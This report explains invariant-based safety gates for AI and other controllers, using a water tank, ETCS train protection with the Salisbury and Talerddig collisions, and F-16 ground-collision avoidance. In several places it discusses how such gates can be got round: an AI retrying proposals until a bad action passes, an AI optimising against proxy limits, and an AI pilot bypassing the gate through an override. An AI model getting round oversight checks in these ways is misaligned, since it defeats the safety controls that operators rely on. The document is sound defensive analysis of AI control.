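# Where Models Are Good Enough to Gate AI Actions with Invariants

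## How a gate based on an invariant works, and what it needs from a model

A gate is a check between a controller and the machine it controls. The controller proposes an action, and the gate passes it, alters it, or replaces it with a safer one. Control theorists call this a safety filter, aerospace engineers call it run-time assurance, and researchers in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and reward) call it a shield. The controller may be a human pilot, conventional code, or an AI. Gates appeal to people who work with AI because the safety argument depends on the gate and a model of the machine, so nobody needs to understand how the AI chose its action, and developers can retrain or replace the AI without redoing the argument.

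The gates in this report enforce an invariant, a property that stays true of a system once it is true. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference, traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a system never to leave a given set of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to learning agents by computing a gate, called a shield, in advance from a statement of what must never happen and a rough model of the agent's surroundings. Engineers now also put language-model planners behind such gates, according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

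A gate based on an invariant gives a guarantee that does not weaken as the number of actions grows, but only while the model holds. If the model fails, the gate may keep passing actions even though the guarantee no longer applies.

### States the system never has to leave

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, set out most of the vocabulary. The *state* is the collection of quantities that suffices to describe a system and predict what it does next; for a drone, position and velocity at least. An *action* is whatever the controller can set at each step. The *disturbance* is everything else that moves the state, such as wind or a worn motor, and it also includes the model's own errors. The designer assumes a bound on it. A model is then a rule f that gives the next state from the present state x, the action u and the disturbance d:

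next x = f(x, u, d)

The *safe set* contains every state in which no defined harm has occurred. (Hsu and colleagues call this the constraint set and use "safe set" for something smaller.) A gate that only keeps the system in the safe set for one more step fails, because an action can break no rule when it is taken and still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. For example, a drone flying too fast towards a wall has hit nothing yet, but no command can prevent the crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control.

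The gate has to keep the system inside the *invariant set*. This is a part of the safe set where every state has some allowed action that keeps the system in the invariant set, whatever the disturbance is within its bound. The controller must commit to the action before the disturbance is known, so the same action has to work against all disturbances within the bound. That action, or the rule that picks it, is the *backup action*.

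The gate passes an action only if the next state will lie in the invariant set for every disturbance within the bound. We can show by induction that a system that starts in the set stays there. Whenever the system is in the set, at least one acceptable action exists, by the definition of the set, and the gate passes only acceptable actions, so the system is also in the set at the next step. This holds for any number of steps, whatever the controller's goal.

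### A tank with one pump

Water tanks are a stock example in this literature, and a small one shows all the parts. The level must stay between 1 and 10 m. At each step an AI sets the inflow, anywhere from 0 to 0.5 m of level. Households draw water at a rate nobody knows in advance, from 0 to 0.3 m per step. The state is the level, and the model is

next level = level + inflow − outflow

Two worst cases settle what the gate may pass. If the households draw the full 0.3, the level must still be at least 1, so the inflow must be at least 1.3 minus the level. If they draw nothing, the level must not exceed 10, so the inflow can be at most 10 minus the level. With the pump's own limits added, the gate allows any inflow

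from max(0, 1.3 − level) to min(0.5, 10 − level)

This range is never empty. It runs from 0.3 to 0.5 at 1 m and shrinks to the single value 0 at 10 m. The AI may choose any inflow within it, for instance to pump at night when power is cheap. There is also a crude backup rule, which a float valve could carry out, that sets the inflow to 0.3 whenever the level is below 5 m and to 0 otherwise.

Now suppose the households can draw 0.6 m per step. At 1 m, even with the pump at full inflow, the level can fall to 0.9 m, so the proof no longer holds. A more cautious choice of set doesn't help, because in the worst case the tank loses at least 0.1 m per step from any level. Even a full tank at full inflow is down to 1 m after 90 steps and below it on the next, so no invariant set exists between 1 and 10 m. The gate's arithmetic is correct, but the assumed maximum draw of 0.3 m per step was false.

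In the tank as first described, the invariant set is the whole safe set, which is unusual and happens because the valve can jump to any setting at once. If the valve can move by at most 0.1 per step, the invariant set is smaller. A valve that has just delivered 0.5 must still deliver at least 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on its way to shut, which adds another metre of water. A tank at 9.5 m with the valve at 0.5 is therefore inside the safe set but will overflow if nobody draws anything. The highest tolerable level is 9 m with the valve at 0.5, and the lowest is 1.3 m with the valve shut. The valve's position is now part of the state, so a gate that used only the level would have the wrong model, however accurate its gauge.

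### Barrier functions

It helps to turn the invariant set into a number. A *barrier function* B is zero or more exactly on the invariant set and negative outside it, so it measures the margin left. For the first tank, B can be the distance to the nearer limit: 1 at a level of 2 m, 1 again at 9 m, and 0 at either end. A gate can then require, for every disturbance within the bound,

B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · B(state)

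where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If B starts at zero or more, then after k steps it is at least (1 − γ) to the power k times its starting value, which is never negative. That is the induction again in one line.

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) use this condition, writing s for γ, in work at the engineering company Bosch (*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*). They explain that the gate only forbids crossing the boundary when γ is 1, but intervenes early and gently when γ is nearer to 0, which suits slow actuators and noisy sensors. With γ at 0.1, the allowed inflows for the tank are as follows.

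| Level (m) | Allowed inflow, γ = 1 | Allowed inflow, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| 5.0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 9.0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.10 |
| 9.8 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

In theory, both columns give the same guarantee. The right-hand one restricts the AI more but keeps the state farther from the edge of the set, which matters when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Wabersich and colleagues also prove that if something pushes the state out of the set, their filter gradually brings it back, provided that a larger set with some robustness margin surrounds the first. The check can be very fast. Theirs took at most 28 microseconds on an electric motor drive that takes a new command every 150 microseconds.

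Finding the invariant set is harder than checking against it. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) sorts the methods into three families, each with a drawback. Reachability analysis computes the set by working backwards from the failures, but the computation grows very quickly with the size of the state, and Wabersich and colleagues put its usual limit below six state variables. Barrier functions take little compute to run, but someone has to construct one, which is difficult when the limits are complicated. Predictive filters avoid both problems but have to solve a new planning problem at every step. A model therefore has to be accurate and also small enough, or simple enough in form, for one of these methods to work with it.

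### Why not just estimate the risk of each action?

A gate could instead estimate the chance that each proposed action does harm, and block the action if that chance is above a threshold. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a risk for each action in each state of a small grid world, and masks the actions whose risk exceeds the threshold. For an agent on slippery ground beside lava, the thresholds were 0.01 and 0.001.

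Small risks add up over many actions. An AI that acts once a minute takes 525,600 actions a year. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, which is far stricter than either threshold, the chance of harm within the year is 1 − 0.999999^525,600, or about 41%. To bring that down to 1%, the risk per action would have to be about one in 52 million. No one could confirm a risk that low by trial, because by the usual rule of thumb, 95% confidence would take about 157 million actions without a single harm, or about 300 years at one action a minute.

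Retries increase the risk that a bad action passes. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that tests each proposal on its own and wrongly passes a bad one 5% of the time. If the AI keeps proposing until something gets through, and the errors are independent, the chance that a bad action passes is 40% after 10 bad proposals and 92% after 50. Retrying adds no risk if the errors all coincide, and the risks add up if they never do. This doesn't require ill intent, since ordinary planners also retry after a rejection. Wan and colleagues propose that the gate work out the whole set of acceptable actions from the state, before any proposal arrives. The risk is then the chance that this set contains even one bad action, however many attempts the AI makes. The tank's gate already does this, since its range of acceptable inflows depends only on the level.

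A gate learned from data has a related weakness. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, built a filter that adjusts its threshold as its errors come in, and proved that its long-run rate of misjudgement stays at or below a level the user picks. They call the guarantee soft, which is fair, because a limit on the error rate still allows errors for as long as the system runs.

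An invariant replaces the risk of each action with the chance that an assumption is false. In a preprint still marked as a draft, Wan and colleagues show that the probability of a violation over a whole run is at most the sum, over the steps, of the chance that the approved set contains a bad action, plus the chance that the design-time proof does not apply. If the gate's computation involves no randomness, all the statistical risk comes from the estimate of the state. If that estimate has an error bound that holds over the whole run at once, the sum over steps also reduces to a single term.

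Relying on a model's assumptions instead of on the AI is a good exchange only for some kinds of assumption. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a model is wrong with probability ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps deserves a confidence of only (1 − ε)^n. This is the same calculation that gave 41%, with the model's errors in place of the AI's. If the tank's bound of 0.3 is a statistical summary of past demand, with a one-in-a-million chance per minute of a larger draw, the invariant moves the risk into the model without removing it. The risk is somewhat smaller there, because an excessive draw does no harm when the tank is half full. If the bound is 0.3 because the outlet pipe cannot carry more, the assumption is either true or false for as long as that pipe is in place, so the chance of error doesn't grow with each step. The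 best cases for gating rest on assumptions of this second kind.

### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues give a general recipe with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including uncertainty. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least a sound bound on the probability that it does. In the tank, the model is the equation for the level together with the bound on outflow, the specification is "between 1 and 10 m", and the verifier is two lines of arithmetic. Other verifiers are more elaborate. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) relies on software that converts a controller written in a formal logic into a program that returns yes or no for any pair of state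 and action.

They require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, it should err towards allowing more than can really happen. They also require that every output pass through the verifier before it reaches the world. Wan and colleagues call this a no-bypass rule, and their theorem fails without it. If the AI can open the valve by some other route, the range of permitted inflows does not constrain it.

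Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are good enough in any given place. People still dispute how much of the world such gates can cover, but we can examine whether the beliefs are good enough for a particular plant without settling that dispute.

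### Six questions

The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions under which engineers have shown that the model, the disturbance bound and the backup action hold. With that term in hand, six questions decide whether a guarantee is worth having in a given setting:

1. Do instruments measure the state?
2. Does the model predict the next state within a stated error?
3. Does a known bound hold on the disturbance?
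4. Does a backup action always exist?
5. Does the safe set capture the harm people fear?
6. Does anything detect a departure from the operating envelope?

The tank's gate can tolerate a gauge that errs by up to 4 m either way, because some inflow is always acceptable at every level consistent with the reading. For example, a reading of 5 m means a level between 1 and 9 m, and any inflow from 0.3 to 0.5 is acceptable throughout that range. A frozen gauge is inadequate because the gate must require an inflow of at least 0.3 at 1 m and allow none at 10 m. If the instruments cannot distinguish these levels, no choice is safe at both. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. For any two states that call for different safe decisions, three quantities must add up to at least 1: the chance that the gate approves something bad, the chance that it fails to be useful, and a measure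 of how well the readings distinguish the two states. When the readings do not distinguish them at all, reliability and usefulness cannot both be high, and more data of the same kind will not help.

A model can have a small prediction error on average and still be unsafe. With the tank at 1 m, a model that understates the fall in level by one centimetre breaks the guarantee. A model that overstates the greatest outflow by 20 cm is safe. It forces the pump to full inflow at 1 m, which leaves the AI no choice of inflow, but no one loses water. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a filter that runs a bank of candidate models side by side. Its central assumption is that at least one candidate's prediction for the barrier is no more optimistic than the real system's behaviour.

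Proofs also exclude some effects, and careful papers list them. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) excludes uncertainty about how strongly each input acts, measurement noise, the effects of sampling, and the error from approximating a curved relationship with a straight one, unless these effects fit its description of model error. For the tank, the first exclusion would cover a worn pump that delivers 80% of what the gate approves. If the level is 1 m and the gate approves 0.3, the tank gets 0.24 and the level ends at 0.94 m.

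Sampling can let a system violate an invariant between time steps even when the proof is correct. The tank's equation gives the level only at the end of each step. If the households draw their 0.3 early in a step and the pump runs late, the level drops to 0.7 m in between. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) studies the same gap in robots. The theory assumes that the filter can act the instant the robot reaches the boundary, but a real controller updates at intervals, and the robot can cross the boundary between updates into a state it cannot escape. Borquez's fix is to compute every state from which the robot could reach the boundary within one interval under the worst-case control and disturbance, and to intervene there.

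A bound on the disturbance always exists, but it may be too wide to be useful. Hsu and colleagues note that a model in which the disturbance may put the system anywhere fits every possible history. Such a model permits no guarantee. The bound must be wide enough to be true and narrow enough to leave an invariant set. For the tank, that means a bound between 0.3, the true figure, and 0.5, the most the pump can match. With a model learned from experience, the designer must also decide what the gate should do where there is no data. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) considers a 100-litre tank with random outflow and a shield built from the agent's own history. The shield allows untried actions, since otherwise the agent could never explore. This is sensible for training in simulation, but it gives up the guarantee wherever the model lacks data.

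For many machines the backup action is to stop. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot that never moves never collides, though some customers may not want it. The machine must also be able to stop in time. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), where the backup is braking, all-time safety requires the filter to look further ahead than the time the vehicle needs to stop. Stopping is the wrong backup for the tank, because the tank drains if the pump is off at 1 m. When an invariant set can't be computed directly, engineers can define it as the states from which a backup manoeuvre ends safely. *Applied Safety Critical Control*, a Caltech thesis, develops this approach.

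Control theory cannot settle whether the safe set excludes the real harm, and neither can a perfect proof that the system stays inside it. A tank whose level stays between 1 and 10 m can be full of contaminated water. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers routinely write specifications for controllers of physical systems, but that the job becomes much harder in more open-ended settings; nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice. The usual solution is a proxy, something measurable that tracks the harm. They warn that proxies that track the harm well in ordinary conditions can stop doing so once a capable system optimises against them. A gate encourages this to some degree, because an AI that gains by working near the limits will spend its time there, where any mismatch between the limit and the real harm matters most.

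The remaining task is to detect when the model's assumptions fail. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) lists the dynamics, the set of disturbances and the perception system among the assumptions under which a filter's safety check is valid, and warns that outside them the check can misrepresent how safe the system is. The filters it proposes can become stricter, but they keep the original guarantee only while the original assumptions hold, so something else has to detect when they fail. This is easy for the tank. The previous level plus the inflow, minus the current level, gives the actual outflow, so the gate can test its own bound at every step. If the outflow is 0.6 with the tank at 5 m, full inflow leaves 40 steps before the level reaches 1 m, which is enough time to call someone or close the outlet. If it is 0.6 with the tank at 1 m, the alarm comes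 at the same time as the harm. Detection is useful only when the system has margin left, which is the best practical reason for setting γ well below 1.

### What "indefinite" means

The guarantee is conditional but has no time limit. If the system starts in the invariant set, and the model, the bound and the backup hold at every step, then no defined harm occurs at any step. Hsu and colleagues complain that critics mistake this for a promise of absolute safety and reject it as impossible, when it only states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified kind of failure.

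The conditions are facts about the world that can change. Pumps wear and gauges drift. If a new housing estate connects to the main, the greatest draw might rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and the theorem, though still true, would no longer apply to the tank. An "indefinite" guarantee therefore lasts only as long as its least durable assumption, which could be anything from a physical constant to last winter's demand figures. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system for signs that the world model has become inaccurate, and switching to a trustworthy backup if it has. They also suggest that operators could deploy an AI for a fixed period, after which it would go into a safe mode unless it passed verification again. For the tank, someone would check the outflow records and the list of new connections before each renewal.

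## Train protection and braking distance

Railways gated drivers' actions long before anyone proposed doing the same for AI. *Automatic train protection* tracks a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver fails to. Its engineers assume that any driver may be tired, distracted or wrong about the speed limit ahead, and they design it to brake in the same way whatever the reason.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the common standard for this equipment. The European Union supports it so that trains can cross borders without interruption. *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (2010) describes ETCS as a set of on-board functions that supervise speed and distance, using data received from the track and by radio. By 2010, important lines in Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland had it.

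### From permission to braking curve

The Cambrian lines in Wales have run under ETCS since 2011. *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains how the system works there.

A control centre radios each train a *movement authority*, which is permission to occupy the track as far as a stated point. The train works out its speed and position from on-board sensors, and corrects the position whenever it passes a *balise*, a beacon at a fixed place on the track. The possible error grows between balises, so the equipment treats the train as longer at each end by the size of that error.

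The equipment calculates a *braking curve* from the authority, the gradient and the speed limits. The curve gives the highest speed, at each point on the approach, from which the train can still stop or slow in time. A cab screen warns the driver as the train gets closer to the curve. In RAIB's test runs, the earliest warning came about 15 seconds before the equipment would intervene, and the last came about one second before, too late for the driver to act. If the train reaches the curve, the equipment cuts the power and applies the full service brake, which the driver cannot release until the train is far enough below the curve. If the train goes further over the curve, the emergency brake comes on and stays on until the train stops.

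All the parts of an invariant-based gate are here. The state is position and speed, and the safe set is every position short of the end of the authority. The invariant set is everything on or under the curve, and the backup action is the brake. The distance a train needs is

stopping distance = v·t + v² / 2b

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite, and b the deceleration that the designer takes as guaranteed. A train at 40 m/s (144 km/h), with a delay of 5 seconds and guaranteed braking of 0.7 m/s², covers 200 m before the brakes bite and 1,143 m after that, or 1,343 m in all. The gate has to brake by then.

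If the rails limit braking to 0.35 m/s², the train needs 200 m plus 2,286 m to stop, a total of 2,486 m. It overruns by 1,143 m and is still moving at 28 m/s (102 km/h) when it passes the point where it should have stopped. The gate acted when its design required, but its value of b was wrong.

### What a proof of the control logic covers

*Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) summarises a case study in which André Platzer and Jan-David Quesel formally checked the ETCS logic. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with step-by-step decisions, and verified safety, controllability, liveness and reactivity. Roughly, this means that the train stays within its authority, can always still brake in time, and makes progress, and that the controller responds soon enough.

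Simple mechanics gives the conditions on the parameters that such logic has to respect. Suppose the controller makes a decision once every ε seconds and the train can accelerate at up to A. If D is the distance left, the train can stop only if

D ≥ v² / 2b

and the gate may allow one more cycle of full acceleration only if

D ≥ v² / 2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because a train with any less distance that accelerates for the whole cycle and then brakes at exactly b runs past its limit. At 40 m/s, with b at 0.7 m/s², A at 0.5 m/s² and a cycle of one second, the extra term is 69 m. The train travels about 40 m of that during the cycle and needs the other 29 m to lose the speed it gained.

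Later proofs use more detailed physical models. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) lists a 2017 verification of train control with air pressure brakes. It also lists a 2022 paper by Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer that verifies controllers for the US Federal Railroad Administration's model of train motion, in which brake forces act against forces from the track. *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021) cites a newer ETCS variant whose real-life demonstration relied on a formal model.

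The two conditions above hold for any positive b, so they remain true when the rails are slippery. But they don't determine the value of b on a given evening, which must still be supplied to the gate.

### What the rails allow

A train's brakes act on its wheels, so they can slow the train only through friction between wheel and rail. On level track the deceleration cannot exceed the coefficient of friction times 9.81 m/s², so braking at 0.7 m/s² needs a coefficient of at least 0.071. The British rail industry classes coefficients of 0.05 to 0.09 as low and typical of autumn mornings. The table gives the shortest stopping distances for the same train from 40 m/s if every wheel used all the available friction.

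| Rail | Coefficient of friction | Best deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, wet or dry | 0.15 or more | 0.7 (limit of the brakes) | 1,343 |
| Bottom of the "low" band | 0.05 | 0.49 | 1,831 |
| Severe contamination | 0.035 | 0.34 | 2,530 |
| Worst damp leaf layers | 0.015 | 0.15 | 5,637 |

The last coefficient comes from industry guidance that RAIB quotes in its report on Salisbury, where the rails were in something like this condition.

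### Salisbury, 2021

On the evening of 31 October 2021, a passenger train from London passed a red signal outside Salisbury and hit the side of another train at about 84 km/h. Fourteen people needed hospital treatment. RAIB's *Collision between passenger trains at Salisbury Tunnel Junction, Wiltshire* (2023) attributes the low friction between the wheels and rails to crushed leaves. Vegetation beside the line had grown denser, and Network Rail, the track's owner, had not managed it effectively on that route or dealt with the leaf contamination. A storm had passed through that morning, and drizzle wetted the leaf film just before the train arrived.

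The driver braked at 138 km/h, about 1,560 m before the signal. A very similar type of train slows at about 0.88 m/s² on good rails, and at that rate this train would have stopped in about 840 m. Based on the recorded speeds, it slowed at an average of roughly 0.27 m/s², even though the driver applied full braking after 6 seconds and the emergency brake 6 seconds later.

The line had the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), a simpler gate than ETCS. TPWS checks speed only at particular places. It detected that the train was going too fast for the red signal and demanded emergency braking 28 seconds after the driver had, so the demand had no effect. RAIB points out that TPWS is designed to reduce the consequences of passing a red signal, not to protect every train at every speed.

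The assumption that the rails would provide enough grip for the braking was wrong. The driver's allowance for slippery rails made matters worse. A colleague had warned him about them, and because he expected poor grip near a fallen tree, he decided to start braking at the tree, later than usual, but failed to see it in the dark.

### Talerddig, 2024

It is unclear whether continuous supervision would have prevented the Salisbury accident. The collision three years later at Talerddig, on the Cambrian lines, is a more direct test. On 21 October 2024 a westbound train was due to wait in a passing loop while an eastbound train went by. The westbound train approached too fast for the loop's 50 km/h limit, and ETCS applied the full service brake at 91 km/h, about 640 m before the stopping point, then the emergency brake 6 seconds later. On this type of train the emergency brake is no stronger than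 the full service brake.

Decelerating at 0.88 m/s², the train would have stopped in about 360 m. It decelerated at only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s² in the loop and passed its stopping point at 54 km/h. Beyond the loop, the track falls at 1 in 56, and RAIB estimates that the peak coefficient of friction there was 0.035. The train no longer slowed, even with the emergency brake still on. It hit the eastbound train at 39 km/h, about 1,080 m past its limit, and a passenger died.

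Network Rail anticipated slippery rails in its 2010 document on braking for the Cambrian lines. It argued that allowing for every level of adhesion would make the system too conservative in normal use, and that drivers would have to adapt when adhesion was very low. So the design relied on the driver in the one condition where the gate's model was known to be wrong. This is reasonable only if the driver can be trusted, and the gate exists because that isn't always true.

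Engineers had also reduced other protection because they trusted the gate. British signalling normally keeps 180 m of clear track beyond a stop signal, but this stopping point had only 81 m. The project had obtained an exemption on the grounds that ETCS would prevent longer overruns. The risk assessment for the whole line was seven pages long and gave a maximum rate of 2 in a billion per train-hour for exceeding a permitted speed or distance. That figure does not apply to slippery rails, because the braking model assumed normal adhesion.

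The model also depended on the train's automatic sander, which it did not include. The sander drops sand on the rails when the wheels slide, and RAIB's simulations indicate that the train would have stopped before its limit if the sander had delivered 2 kg a minute. It failed, probably because of an electrical fault. Staff had tested it the day before, but the test button's circuit bypassed the faulty parts, so the sander appeared to work. The train also had a separate emergency sander, but the driver did not think to use it.

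### Replacing the driver

Driverless metros already divide the work as a gated AI would, with one system driving the train and another protecting it. For main lines, researchers are at least studying automated driving strategies. The survey of railway tools cites a 2020 paper that synthesises a driving strategy for autonomous trains on a moving-block railway, where each train's limit moves with the train in front. Any such driver, learned or hand-written, could work under ETCS, since the braking curve depends on the train's position and speed.

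On a line like the Cambrian, an AI driver would have no tacit duty to be careful in autumn unless someone gave it one, so the allowance for slippery rails would have to move from the driver to the gate. Forecasts already provide some of the information needed. On the day of the Salisbury accident, the forecast for the route put the adhesion risk at 7 out of 10, and a gate could assume a lower braking rate b on such days.

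An AI rewarded for punctuality would also probably drive closer to the braking curve than human drivers do, so it would depend on b being right at almost every stop. ETCS lets drivers brake later than lineside signals do, which makes room for more trains, and drivers already follow the screen closely. The data recorder on one Cambrian train logged 17 automatic brake interventions in 21 days. The operator did not know how common these were because it lacked the software to read the recorder.

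### Six answers for trains

Instruments measure a train's position and speed well, and the equipment tracks its own position error, but they do not measure the friction of the rail ahead. Friction is a missing part of the state, like the valve position in the tank, and can be determined only by braking. It also varies over short distances. At Salisbury, investigators found medium to heavy contamination on the accident line at places where the adjacent line had very little. The driver had used the adjacent line hours earlier without noticing any problem.

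Once the friction is known, the braking model is very good, because it describes the mechanics of a heavy object on a surveyed track. The train also has to receive the correct speed limits. The Cambrian Coast line lost safety-critical signalling data in October 2017, and Stewart (2024), writing for the UK's rail regulator, was still closing recommendations from the incident more than six years later.

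The weak part of the case is the disturbance bound. The tightest bound that is always true would be something like the last row of the table, which makes stopping distances about four times as long. On a 1 in 56 slope, that bound leaves no invariant set, because gravity accelerates the train at 0.175 m/s² and friction could slow it by only 0.147 m/s². A useful bound therefore has to vary with the place and the weather, and people have to clear leaves and maintain sanders to keep it true.

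The specification is unusually good because "Do not pass this point" is a measurable condition, and two trains that both obey it cannot collide. Slippery rails are detected quickly, but only once the train is already relying on its brakes to stop. At Talerddig, the system that controls wheel slide was active about a second after full braking began. Testing the brakes earlier on the same stretch of track would give the gate this information while there was still distance to spare.

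### Why standstill makes this case easy

The backup action, braking, ends in a state that needs almost no further control. A train at rest has a stopping distance of zero, and its brakes can hold it there indefinitely. The gate therefore only has to predict the next couple of kilometres, however long the train has been running. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and a power grid cannot pause, so both need a backup that keeps working.

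A stopped train is safe partly because the signalling reserves the track around it, and this protection fails if another train cannot stop. RAIB concluded that halting the eastbound train at Talerddig would have reduced the force of the collision but would not have prevented it. The guarantee therefore has to cover every train that could reach the same stretch of line.

An unnecessary stop delays the train and irritates some passengers, so engineers can choose a cautious value for b, the assumed braking rate. If they reduce it from 0.7 to 0.35 m/s² on the stretches and days when the rails are likely to be slippery, the maximum approach speed in the example falls from 40 m/s (144 km/h) to 29 m/s (104 km/h) with the same 1,343 m available.

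## Aircraft collision avoidance and learned pilots

An aeroplane must keep moving to stay in the air, so its backup action has to be a manoeuvre, such as a pull-up or a turn, and the gate has to keep the aircraft in states from which it can still fly that manoeuvre. F-16 fighters have carried a gate like this since 2014. Airliners carry a related system that warns pilots about other aircraft. The US Air Force now lets learned pilots, which are control programs trained by machine learning, fly a modified F-16.

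### A backup that keeps flying

An aircraft has too many state variables for engineers to compute its largest invariant set, so they define one through a single backup manoeuvre, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a precise version. From the present state, the gate simulates the backup manoeuvre for the next T seconds and computes

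margin = min(least clearance during the T seconds, margin inside a holding condition at the end)

The holding condition is one the aircraft can maintain from then on, such as level flight away from the obstacle. If the margin is zero or more, the aircraft can escape by flying the backup manoeuvre now. Every later state on that escape path also has a margin of zero or more, so the induction from the water tank example applies here. This safe set is smaller than it could be, since a different manoeuvre might succeed where the chosen one fails.

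As a simplified example, suppose that an aircraft is sinking at 100 m/s towards flat ground. The backup is a 5 g pull-up with the wings level. One g cancels the aircraft's weight, and the other four, about 39 m/s², reduce the sink rate. If one second passes before the pull takes effect, the recovery costs

100 × 1 + 100² / (2 × 39) = 100 + 128 = 228 m

The gate has to act while the aircraft is at least 228 m above the ground. This is the formula for a train's stopping distance turned on its side, and it grows just as quickly with speed. At a sink rate of 200 m/s the recovery costs 713 m. (The example treats lift as vertical, which understates the loss in a steep dive.)

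The aircraft has a large advantage over the train because its pull-up depends mostly on its own airspeed, weight and height, which it can measure or estimate before the manoeuvre starts.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of where it is or pass out in a hard turn. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, calls this the most common cause of aircraft losses and deaths in fighters. AFRL and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes.

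Auto GCAS uses satellite and inertial navigation to place the aircraft on a digital terrain map. An engineer on the project told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system builds a two-dimensional profile of the highest points ahead and constantly recalculates the recovery path. If the path would touch the profile, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Using the highest points is cautious because, if the map is right, the real ground is never higher than the profile.

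Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 ft above the ground. The simplified formula gives a height loss of about 1,240 m (4,100 ft) at the average sink rate, which was more than 270 m/s.

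In testing, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the usual rule of thumb, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560 under test conditions. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software, and the Air Force credited it with four saves. Lockheed Martin later counted 10 pilots and 9 aircraft saved, according to Defence Blog. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a projection that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16, so the number of lives saved has already matched the forecast. The F-35 received the system in 2019. Asia Times later reported that 92% of the Air Force's F-35As had the software, but that it had not yet saved one.

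These counts cover only saves and leave out any aircraft that hit the ground with the system on board, so they show that the gate works but not how often it fails. The pilot can also override the system, which is sensible for a human, but an AI pilot with the same switch could bypass the gate.

### Late intervention and false alarms

Pilots dislike a gate that interrupts them when they are in no danger, and they may switch it off if they distrust it. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives two conditions for a recovery without false alarms. The recovery must use the strongest command allowed, and the aircraft must just touch the edge of a buffer zone when it is closest to the ground. A gentler or earlier recovery would sometimes interrupt a pilot who still had time to pull up.

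A last-second recovery at full strength has no margin except the buffer. In the example above, if the aircraft achieves 35 m/s² instead of 39, the recovery takes 15 m more height. Another 0.2 seconds of delay adds 20 m. A 35 m buffer would cover both errors, but a designer who worries about the map's accuracy might prefer 100 m. If a pilot plans to pull out at 5 g with 60 m to spare, the 100 m buffer would cause a false alarm that the 35 m buffer would avoid.

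Singletary and colleagues' gate, Guardrails, intervenes earlier and more gently by mixing the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is e^(−β × margin), where β is a positive number the designer picks, so the share is close to zero far from a limit and reaches one at the limit. The team first ran the gate on small quadrotors, which can stop and hover. A jet cannot, so they gave it a level 180-degree turn as its backup.

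In September 2024 the system flew on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The limits were a load between 0.2 and 4 g, an artificial floor at 18,700 ft, a ceiling at 22,700 ft, and a geofence (a vertical boundary drawn on the map). The jet stayed inside the altitude limits and the geofence every time. It exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g because the model treats the control response as a simple lag, while the real response is more complicated.

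Because the gate intervened gently, it began to act well before the jet reached the floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more weight near the limit, but the pilot would have had less control there.

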